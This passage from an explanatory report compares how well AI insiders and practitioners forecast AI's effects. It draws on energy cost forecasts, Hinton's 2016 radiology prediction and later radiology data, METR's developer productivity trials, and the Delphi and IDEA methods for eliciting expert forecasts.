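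So a nurse who is excellent at spotting infections may be a poor judge of how fast hospitals adopt software. Her hospital might replace its records system twice in her career, with different suppliers and rules each time, and it takes years to find out how well each system worked. Two cases are too few to learn from, and the second may mislead her about the third. A new technology often meets neither condition, even for people who know their field thoroughly.

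Practitioners may be reliable on smaller parts of the same question. A purchasing manager who runs thirty tenders a year knows how long a contract takes, because the steps repeat and she can compare each guess with the date the tender ended. She probably has no such basis for estimating what share of the country's hospital wards will use AI in 2029.

You can't tell from a practitioner's confidence which kind of question she is answering. Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel sure when their information is consistent, whether or not it is reliable. A hospital director who has heard the same story about a failed AI project from five colleagues may feel very sure, though all five may have heard it from one person.

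Practitioners can also make their own forecasts come true. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He was usually right because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so infected them himself. Similarly, a manager who is certain that nurses will reject a new system, and therefore skimps on training them, may cause a rejection that seems to confirm the forecast.

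### Specialists in politics and in new technology

The best-known test of subject experts' forecasts is by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. According to a review of his book *Expert Political Judgment* on the economics site Econlib (2005), he collected forecasts from several hundred specialists over twenty years, on a similarly large number of questions. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this more to the task than to the experts, arguing that large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead.

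Tetlock asked about political and economic events that no one person sees repeat, so his result is weak evidence about whether a purchasing manager can predict next year's tenders. It applies much better to a question such as "How many nurses will the country employ in 2040?", where a lifetime in nursing doesn't justify giving someone's forecast extra weight.

In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy studied people closer to a technology, using large surveys about future technology from Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998. Both were Delphi surveys, in which a panel answers questions, sees the group's answers and then answers again. The panellists rated their own expertise, which Tichy found to be a reasonable way to identify experts. But those who gave themselves the top rating tended to be too optimistic. He thinks this is because they were personally involved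 and underestimated how hard it is to turn an idea into a product and get people to use it.

Few long-range forecasts from 1998 could have reached their target dates when Tichy wrote, so his evidence mostly concerns how top experts differed from less specialised panellists, who may have been wrong themselves. His top experts also resemble AI insiders more than they resemble ward nurses. Among practitioners, his finding best fits the doctor who runs the hospital's AI programme, who is also the most likely to answer an invitation to forecast.

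### Energy experts and falling costs

Energy offers a cleaner test, because researchers can compare old cost forecasts with actual costs. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks forecasts for 2019 from expert surveys and from simple models that use only past data against the actual costs that year. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies: nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to split water and make hydrogen.

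Some of the models assume that cost falls by the same percentage every year, which is a version of Moore's law. Others use Wright's law, under which cost falls by the same percentage every time the total amount ever built doubles:

later cost = starting cost × (1 − L)^d

Here L is the learning rate and d is the number of doublings. If a technology has a learning rate of 20% and the total built grows eightfold, which is three doublings, the cost falls to 0.8³, or about 51%, of its starting level.

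Each expert forecast came with a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so about one outcome in ten would fall outside the ranges if they were well calibrated. The experts were overconfident, and actual 2019 costs fell outside their ranges much more often than outside the models', although some of the experts' ranges did contain them. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Both experts and models were too pessimistic about the technology, overestimating costs for five of the six.

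Meng and colleagues suspect that widespread climate policies and market forces changed the energy sector in ways that both the trend-based and the expert forecasts missed. Onshore wind power, for example, became roughly a third cheaper between 2014 and 2019, while turbines grew faster than the industry had expected and governments replaced fixed payments with auctions.

Experts may also avoid predicting rapid change to protect their reputations. Ajay Gambhir, who researches energy costs, told the business news site Quartz that "experts risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast. A doctor who tells colleagues that AI will soon do much of their work runs a similar risk. Saying "not in my lifetime" is safer, because the doctor will probably have retired before anyone checks the forecast.

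These results don't show that trend models always beat expert forecasts. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* quotes the researchers' warnings, including that they could compare only a few technologies, whose costs are correlated, over at most ten years. Trend models also need an existing trend to extend, so for a technology that hardly anyone has bought yet, expert opinion may be all there is.

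In that case it helps to ask experts an easier question than what a technology will cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's components are and how much each one has to be customised, then looked up how quickly the costs of similar technologies had fallen. When they tested this on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

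A forecaster could treat hospitals in the same way. A ward manager can say whether an AI records system would need to be set up separately on every ward and whether it has to connect to other software. Those answers help the forecaster judge whether the system belongs with the 36-year climb of electric motors or the 7-year climb of subsidised health records, without the manager having to name a year.

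Experts can be too pessimistic about a technology without being too pessimistic about its use. Quartz notes that while renewable energy costs were lower than experts had forecast, adoption lagged because of climate politics and opposition from established energy companies. A forecaster who corrected the experts' cost forecasts would have had no grounds for applying the same correction to their views on planning permission.

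### Biologists and a test that AI had already passed

Practitioners also misjudge what AI can already do. The Forecasting Research Institute's memo *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study, published in July 2025, in which the institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. One question was when a language model would match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

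According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, both groups expected this kind of capability to arrive in 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could already match the virologists. The forecasts were therefore about five years too late.

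The biologists knew far more than almost anyone about what the test demanded, but they lacked up-to-date knowledge of the models, which an evaluator at an AI lab could have supplied. The generalists lacked it too, much as they did on the benchmarks in the previous section. We can't tell from one early result on one test how large such errors usually are. But it fits the energy result: in both cases, people who knew the subject well expected the technology to move more slowly than it did.

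The experts had also answered questions about what would follow if a model matched the virologists. Their mistake about the date did not affect those answers, which anyone could use once a model had done so.

A forum post called *Overconfident Pessimism* points out that some scientists contradict themselves about technology. They say that nobody can predict when a specific invention will arrive, but also that it certainly won't be soon. Anyone who knows so little about the timing can't rule out an early date. The post recommends the standard remedy of looking for reasons one's first answer could be wrong.

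### What workers want and what AI can do

The largest survey to compare workers' views with those of AI specialists is in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025). For tasks that they do themselves, 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI system to do each one if it could do it completely. Then 52 researchers and developers of AI agents rated how far existing systems could automate the tasks. The survey collected ratings from both groups for 844 tasks but no forecasts. Shao and colleagues sorted the tasks into four zones.

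| | AI can do it now | AI can't do it yet |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers want it automated** | "Green light" | "R&D opportunity" |
| **Workers don't want it automated** | "Red light" | "Low priority" |

Workers favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks, most often to free up time for more valuable work. The rank correlation between the workers' wishes and the specialists' ratings of what AI can do was only 0.17, where 1 would mean that both put the tasks in the same order and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. Squaring 0.17 shows that one ranking accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other, so a list of the tasks that AI can do is almost no help in guessing which ones workers would like to hand over.

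Workers and specialists also rated how much human involvement each task needs, on a five-level scale. They chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks. On 47.5%, workers wanted more human involvement than the specialists thought necessary, as one would expect. On the remaining quarter or so, workers were willing to leave more to AI than the specialists thought it could handle, so it would be misleading to say simply that practitioners resist AI.

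Workers' desire for automation had little to do with actual use of AI. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for just 1.26% of conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai in December 2024 and January 2025. If use were spread evenly across all 104 occupations, those ten would account for nearly 10%. Shao and colleagues conclude that usage data may lag behind what workers need. Other factors could also explain the gap. Some of those occupations may employ few people, and a clerk who wants to automate her invoices can't do so until her employer connects an AI system to the accounts.

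So in the nursing example, these wishes are evidence about only one part of one step, whether nurses would use a system the hospital had already bought, and not about whether it will buy one. The specialists' ratings also call for caution because they date from the first half of 2025, and AI can now do many more of the tasks. Even then, the raters agreed with one another only moderately (0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

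### What practitioners know about delays

Interviews are better than ratings for learning why a tool goes unused. Yu and colleagues didn't ask their 16 interviewees for dates, but the answers show a good deal about which uses come first.

Professionals start by using AI where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. Medical interviewees said that most AI models in use handled low-stakes work such as administration. A public-health worker was happy to ask AI for spreadsheet formulas, because a wrong formula doesn't work. Journalists, lawyers and public-sector staff were using AI to search through large collections of documents. Doctors also have to read through long patient histories, but the medical interviewees said they seldom used AI for this. They doubted that the tools were safe or added much to their existing methods, and they didn't know who would be liable for a mistake.

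One medical interviewee, thinking of malpractice insurance, didn't want an algorithm's instructions "unless they're going to take the liability away". Some companies that sell AI to law firms have tried to do roughly that by promising to cover losses from a chatbot's errors, but the lawyer still has to answer to the client. A lawyer would know this, but an AI insider who read about such a promise might think it solved the liability problem.

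Practitioners can also say which delays overlap. Suppose a hospital's insurer needs 18 months to approve an AI records system, buying it takes 12 months, and installation and training take 6. If these steps have to happen one after another, they take 36 months. If the hospital can run its purchasing process while the insurer decides, they take 24. For a system that works by the end of 2027, the hospital would be using it by the end of 2030 in the first case and by the end of 2029, the deadline in the nursing example, in the second. An AI researcher is unlikely to know which total is right, but a purchasing manager has probably been through the process.

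### Where practitioners go wrong

Practitioners' most common mistake is probably judging AI by the last version they tried. A public-health worker told Yu and colleagues that they had asked a model for ways to explain vaccines to different communities, and it suggested a bulletproof vest analogy for Black and African American communities. When the worker tried again more recently, the model no longer did this. Few people retest a tool that has embarrassed them, so many practitioners must be basing their forecasts on failures that developers have since fixed. Before using a practitioner's forecast, it is worth asking which system they last tried, and when.

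Practitioners may also defend their occupation. Shao and colleagues found that workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (correlation −0.28) and tasks where they feared for their jobs (−0.22). Workers in arts, design and media favoured automating only 17.1% of their tasks, and one said, "I would never use AI to like replace artists." The speaker was describing what they would do themselves, which doesn't predict what publishers will do. Shao and colleagues add that some workers may have hidden their real views because they worried about job security or surveillance.

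But these correlations are weak, and fear of being replaced wasn't the main source of doubt. When the workers were asked how they imagined using AI in their daily work, 28% expressed fear or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% distrusted its accuracy or reliability (about 13% of the whole sample), and 23% feared that it would replace them (about 6%). Better models could win over some of the workers who distrust AI, and insiders can help estimate when, but such models wouldn't reassure the workers who fear being replaced and might alarm them further.

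Opposition to a tool can still be good evidence if the people who object can block it. Nurses' dislike of an AI records system belongs in the forecast if they can choose whether to use it, but it matters much less if the health ministry can order every ward to use it. In that case, the person to interview is a ministry official.

The third mistake is to overlook newcomers who bypass the profession. The evidence for it is thinner and rests mostly on what practitioners can see. A solicitor knows how slowly her firm is adopting AI, but she doesn't see the tenants who ask a chatbot to check a lease instead of becoming her clients. Doctors may be missing something similar, since Yu and colleagues cite research in which patients preferred AI's replies to clinicians' replies.

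New organisations can change the overall adoption rate even if a practitioner is exactly right about existing ones. Suppose a manager correctly expects 10% of today's clinics to use an AI system in three years. If new clinics that all use it have taken 5% of the market by then, the overall share is 0.95 × 10% + 5%, or 14.5%. This matters little for public hospitals, where few newcomers can enter, but a great deal for translation or bookkeeping, where a newcomer needs little more than a website and customers can switch in an afternoon.

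## Two cases where both groups forecast the same outcome

AI insiders and practitioners have seldom made checkable forecasts of the same outcome. The best examples so far come from radiology and software development. A leading insider made a public forecast about radiologists in 2016, radiologists answered surveys on the subject soon afterwards, and ten years of results are now available. In software, METR ran an experiment and asked both groups to forecast its result.

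### Hinton's three claims

At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. The New Republic quotes him as saying "people should stop training radiologists now" and calling it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. (Deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, trains neural networks with many layers.) He added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, remembers that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling himself.

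Hinton claimed that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five to ten years, and that we should therefore stop training radiologists. Gans points out that only the prediction about reading scans was within Hinton's expertise. The advice about training also depends on whether insurers and regulators would accept a report without a doctor, how much of a radiologist's job consists of reading scans, and how many scans other doctors will order. Gans and his co-authors later examined radiologists' work for their book *Prediction Machines* and listed several tasks that would remain for people, such as overruling the machine because of information it didn't have.

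### What radiologists expected

In November and December 2018, the European Society of Radiology emailed about 24,000 members to ask what they expected from AI in the next five to ten years. Codari, Melazzini and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of artificial intelligence on radiology*, report that 675 (2.8%) completed the survey. Half of them worked at universities or teaching hospitals and a fifth already used AI, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most members.

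They disagreed about whether AI would change the number of jobs. About 32% expected an increase, 23% a decrease, and 44% no effect. They were split almost evenly on the amount of reporting work, with 256 expecting less and 248 expecting more. They agreed much more about where AI would matter first, and 62% named breast imaging. More than half also thought patients would refuse a report that no doctor had approved.

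A second survey, in 2019, reached 1,041 radiologists and trainees, most of them in Europe. Huisman, Ranschaert and colleagues (2021), in *An international survey on AI in radiology in 1041 radiologists*, asked what AI would do in the longer term. As many as 78% expected it to act as a second reader, checking scans alongside a radiologist, and 47% expected it to replace radiologists partially. Only 3% expected full replacement. (The paper is inconsistent here: its text gives 31 people for that answer and its table gives 11, which would be 1%.)

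Radiologists who knew more about AI were closer to Hinton's view. Their odds of expecting partial replacement were about four times those of the least knowledgeable group, after adjusting for age, workplace and other differences. So some of the gap between insiders and practitioners may have come from practitioners knowing less about AI, although people who expect AI to matter are also more likely to study it.

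### What AI can do with a scan

The strongest evidence for Hinton's claim about reading comes from mammograms, the breast X-rays used in cancer screening. In European programmes, two radiologists usually read each one. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas.

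*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance, but the researchers had set out to show only that AI did not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20%.

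An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). But a radiologist still read every scan, and Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

Other researchers have tested AI on its own. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another Swedish trial, in which AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists did (interval 93% to 104%). *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. With 39 months of follow-up, the system caught 54.1% of the cancers and the first radiologist to read each scan caught 43.7%, though the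 system raised slightly more false alarms. But when the researchers ran it at 12 working sites, they had to reset its alarm threshold because the new scans differed too much from the old ones.

Radiologists read much more than mammograms. Knowable Magazine reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI by early 2026, about three-quarters of them for radiology. According to an article that Gans quotes, most radiology models look for a single finding in a single type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even part of a day's work.

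Five years after the conference, Hinton's claim had failed, because the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening had only just started recruiting. After ten years, it is right about screening mammograms and unproven for much of the rest. Hinton's own assessment is similar. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

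### Why hospitals still need radiologists

The advice to stop training was wrong at both dates. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Gans cites a record 1,208 training places in 2025.

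O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, mark the anniversary of the forecast by citing a shortage of 600 "imaging techs" in the San Francisco Bay Area. These techs operate the scanners; they are not radiologists, and Hinton's forecast did not mention them.

Bad advice about training takes years to undo. Radiology training in the US often lasts five or six years, so a doctor who began in 2016 would have finished in 2021 or 2022, when employers were still struggling to hire. The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, knows a few people who chose other careers because of forecasts like Hinton's.

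Hinton's advice failed because a capable AI system does not automatically change employment. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so a hospital that left the reading to AI would lose that income. Radiology caseloads also rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools have made scans cheaper and faster to produce.

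Payment also affects which tools hospitals buy. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) summarises a report by the company MedScout, which found that reimbursement determines which imaging tools become widespread, and that hospitals short of radiologists buy AI to get through more scans. The radiologists in Huisman and colleagues' survey had most often named ethical and legal issues (62%) and lack of knowledge (57%) as the hurdles. The paper's list of hurdles includes the cost of the software but not reimbursement.

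There is also a medical argument for keeping a doctor involved. Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz gave Knowable Magazine the hypothetical example of a tool that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. He argues that replacing the radiologists would still be a mistake, because they would catch some of the 5% that the tool misses. This works only if they know when to overrule the tool. Knowable Magazine cites a study in which even experienced radiologists became much less accurate at reading mammograms after seeing wrong suggestions from an AI system. Knowing when to overrule AI takes training. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) argues that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes.

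### A forecast of radiologists' hours

Langlotz also directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, so he belongs to both groups. Unlike Hinton, he forecast the effect of AI task by task. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, Langlotz (2025) estimated how radiologists divide their time and how much each of 15 kinds of AI tool would change each task within five years, then multiplied the effects together.

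For example, Langlotz assumes that AI will clear 40% of X-rays as normal without a radiologist, that detection tools will save 5% of the time spent on the rest, and that AI-drafted reports will save 20% of what remains. That leaves 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 46%, of the original time. A forecaster who expects Medicare's rule to stay can drop the first factor, which leaves 76%. Across all tasks and scan types, Langlotz expects radiologists' hours to fall by 33%, with a range from 14% to 49%.

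Langlotz thinks growth in the number of scans will more than make up for the 33% cut in hours, so radiologists are unlikely to lose their jobs, but his own figures make that less certain. To cancel the cut, the number of scans would have to grow by 49% in five years (1 ÷ 0.67 = 1.49). CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled in the past decade, or grew about 41% per five years. At that rate, total hours would still fall by about 5%. If scans grow only as fast as caseloads did between 2018 and early 2025, hours would fall by about a fifth. If the cut is only 14%, his low estimate, hours would hold steady or rise at either growth rate. Langlotz says his projection is probably near the upper end, because many hospitals won't adopt all these tools, and the present shortage of radiologists could absorb some of the cut.

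Many of the inputs are his own judgment, because no one has measured the effects. The time shares come from two small studies, one of 14 Canadian radiologists and one of a single trainee specialist, which put performing and interpreting scans at 67% of the job. The article Gans quotes puts diagnosis at about a third. The definitions differ, but if the lower figure is closer to the time AI can save, the forecast is much too high. Langlotz is also less enthusiastic about the products hospitals already have. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), he says detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to check which alarms are false.

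The 44% saving in Sweden is a poor guide to the US. It came mostly from dropping the second radiologist on low-risk mammograms, and American clinics normally use only one. To save as much time, they would have to let AI read some mammograms alone.

### A trial that both groups misjudged

The trial in which software developers took 19% longer with AI also tested forecasters. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each of the 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's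 Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

METR also described the experiment to economists and to machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at frontier AI labs, and paid them more for better forecasts.

| Who | Change in time taken when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economists | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| 16 developers, before starting | 24% less |
| The same developers, afterwards | 20% less |
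| Measured result | 19% more (interval 2% to 39% more) |

The insiders and the economists made almost the same forecast, and both were wrong. Relying on the same evidence would explain their agreement. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which AI sped up short, artificial coding tasks by 56% and 21%, with a midpoint of 38.5%. Whether or not the experts reasoned this way, results from small, self-contained tasks were a bad guide to large projects that people already knew very well.

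The developers did better but still got the direction wrong, even after weeks of using the tools. Becker and colleagues found evidence that five things contributed to the slowdown: the developers' excessive optimism, their familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, the AI's unreliable output (the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions) and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked.

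The developers knew which tasks suited AI, though they were wrong about how much it helped overall. The slowdown shrank steadily as the time they expected to save increased, and AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save a third or more of their time. They were also fairly good at predicting how long tasks would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

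So a forecaster could rely on practitioners to rank tasks, but use a measurement for the average effect. A hospital could ask its nurses which records AI would speed up most, then time the work on a few wards to find out by how much. Becker and colleagues warn that their sample is too small for firm conclusions about subsets of tasks, but asking practitioners takes little effort.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

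METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut those ten developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change in time.

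METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because AI's popularity distorted the experiment. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

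Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI would halve the time for three of them and make no difference to the other seven. AI would save her 15 hours out of 100. If she keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the trial will measure no saving.

When an experiment becomes impractical, surveys are the obvious substitute. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked how much more value they were producing, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The speed figure is higher because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard for data that doesn't need one.

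Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The median respondent also recalled that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The developers in that trial were different people doing different work, but they had also remembered a gain.

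### Code written and software released

Two studies from 2026 use records of what developers produced. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The measure was pull requests (proposed changes to the code), and the company reached the target in the tenth month. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

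The researchers' cautious estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's output by 1.46. They can't tell how much of the remaining increase also came from AI, because so much else changed at the same time. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase doesn't just reflect developers splitting their work into smaller pieces. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in newer code. In projects that began before 2022, the increase was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. This fits METR's first trial, in which the projects were also old.

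The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to review. The company responded by automating more of the review. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The proportion of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose, but their total use in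 the first three months didn't.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains as a case of weak links. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can stand in for the other, is 0.25. This is low. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage of production and equal weights, it gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

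If code and effort both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. More effort from the people who review and release the software, or AI that can do their part, would raise it further. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps go unused because they are poor or because customers haven't found them yet. Their data also leave out software that companies write for themselves.

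Other reported figures are larger. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counted 16.46 million public commits credited to an AI tool in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier, but notes that this doesn't show how much more usable software exists. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that under standard economic assumptions, this increase would mean each researcher's output had more than doubled. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as good as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

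| Measure | With AI, compared with before or without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code per GitHub developer (Demirer and colleagues) | 17.3 times |
| Code merged per day at Anthropic (Kwa) | 8 times |
| Speed, by workers' own estimate (METR) | 3 times |
| Commits per GitHub developer (Demirer and colleagues) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests per developer at one company (He and colleagues) | 2.1 times, of which 1.46 times attributed to AI |
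| Value of work, by workers' own estimate (METR) | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Releases per GitHub developer (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.3 times |
| Speed on chosen tasks, second trial (METR) | 1.04 to 1.22 times |
| Speed on chosen tasks, first trial (Becker and colleagues) | 0.84 times |

An insider who sees the merged code and a customer who sees the releases could give honest answers that differ by a factor of six. They can close this gap only by agreeing on the measure before they forecast.

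### Why the errors differed

The forecast about radiology jobs was wrong because it misjudged the rules, the rest of the radiologist's work and the demand for scans. Radiologists knew the first two from daily experience. In the software trial, developers had no regulator or insurer to satisfy, and they could use the tools from the first day. The remaining uncertainty was how much each use would help, and neither group knew that until METR timed the work.

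Radiologists and developers were nevertheless both good at identifying where AI would be useful. Most of the radiologists who answered the European survey expected AI to matter first in breast imaging, which later produced the best trial evidence, and the developers knew which tasks suited AI. Neither group could say how large the effect would be. The radiologists were evenly split on whether their workload would rise or fall, and it is still hard to say that either half was right, because workloads rose but mostly for reasons other than AI.

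Who has the authority to remove a human step also matters. The company that He and colleagues studied could decide for itself to hand much of its code review to AI, and did so within a year. An American hospital can't do the same with X-rays until Medicare changes its payment rule. Insiders' expectation that better models will remove bottlenecks is therefore more plausible for code review than for radiology, even if the models are equally good at both.

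The result also depends on when a forecast is scored. Hinton was wrong after five years and partly right after ten. The developers' forecast of 24% less time was wrong in early 2025, but the ten who returned for the second trial saved about 18%, and the interval around that figure includes 24%. This is only weak support for their forecast, which was about the tools they had at the time. Scoring people only at their first deadline treats being early as being wrong, while repeatedly extending the deadline means never catching a mistake. It is better to ask at the start for a probability at each of several dates. If Hinton had given separate probabilities for 2021 and 2026, he could have put a number on the doubt in "it might be 10 years", and medical students choosing a career in 2016 would have had more information.

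## Collecting the forecasts and judging how independent they are

The 88 economists and machine-learning experts who forecast METR's first software trial agreed closely and were wrong. Such agreement is much weaker evidence if most of the forecasters had read the same two experiments. So anyone collecting forecasts needs to know what each person thought before hearing from the others, and what they based it on.

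### The procedure

For the nursing question, a health ministry could collect forecasts like this:

1. Choose people separately for each step. AI researchers and evaluators forecast whether the system will work, hospital lawyers and insurers whether the rules will permit it, and purchasing managers and nurses whether wards will use it. Five to ten people of each kind are usually enough.
2. Send everyone the same briefing, with the exact definition of the outcome, the base rate, the latest test results for AI-written records and an account of how hospitals buy software. Practitioners should also try a current system, since many last used an old one.
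3. Ask each person privately for a range, a best estimate, their reasons and the evidence that mattered most to them.
4. Circulate the reasons without names and let people question them.
5. Ask everyone privately for a second estimate. Nobody has to agree with anyone else.
6. Keep both rounds.

The briefing can cause shared errors, because people tend to stay close to the first number they see. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*) gave participants past data only when it was public and they needed it to understand a question. For impact forecasts, including the base rate is probably worth the risk, since many insiders have never seen one. An organiser who worries about the risk can withhold the base rate from a random half of the panel in the first round and compare the two halves' answers.

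### Delphi and IDEA

In a Delphi study, such as the technology surveys that Tichy examined, a facilitator circulates the panel's answers without names between rounds. The panellists never meet, so they can't defer to the most senior person, but they depend on the facilitator to pass on anything important, as OTexts' *The Delphi method* points out.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi survey in which 272 AI experts rated the likelihood and severity of 24 risks. They chose Delphi partly to expose real disagreements and partly to remove false ones, which arise when experts interpret a definition differently. But their own scale left room for false disagreements, because its worst level of harm covered both a million deaths and $100 billion in losses. They acknowledge that experts may have had different harms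 in mind. An expert thinking of a financial crash and one thinking of a pandemic could give very different probabilities without disagreeing about the likelihood of either.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a two-round version of Delphi. Hemming and colleagues tried it on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of coral-eating starfish that divers would count on one reef. Monitoring programmes were due to publish the answers within months.

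For each quantity, participants gave a lower bound, an upper bound, a best estimate and their confidence that the truth lay between the bounds. Earlier research had found that people are less overconfident when they choose the confidence level themselves. The facilitator then stretched or shrank every range to 80% so that people could compare them:

new lower bound = best − (best − lower) × 80 ÷ confidence

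The upper bound works the same way. Suppose a ward manager's best estimate is that 20% of wards will use the system, with a range of 10% to 40% and 60% confidence. Rescaled to 80% confidence, her range is about 7% to 47%. Participants saw these rescaled ranges and could change them if they didn't match their beliefs.

Next, the facilitator divided the participants into groups of nine or ten, showed each group its members' anonymous estimates and passed comments between them by email for ten days. Some comments about the starfish corrected plain mistakes. One participant changed an estimate from 60 per survey tow to 0.6. Another, who had thought the reef was closer to a different town, cut their estimate to 4. The divers counted 0.14, so both revised estimates were still far too high. The facilitator also reworded two of the 14 questions that had turned out to be ambiguous in the first round.

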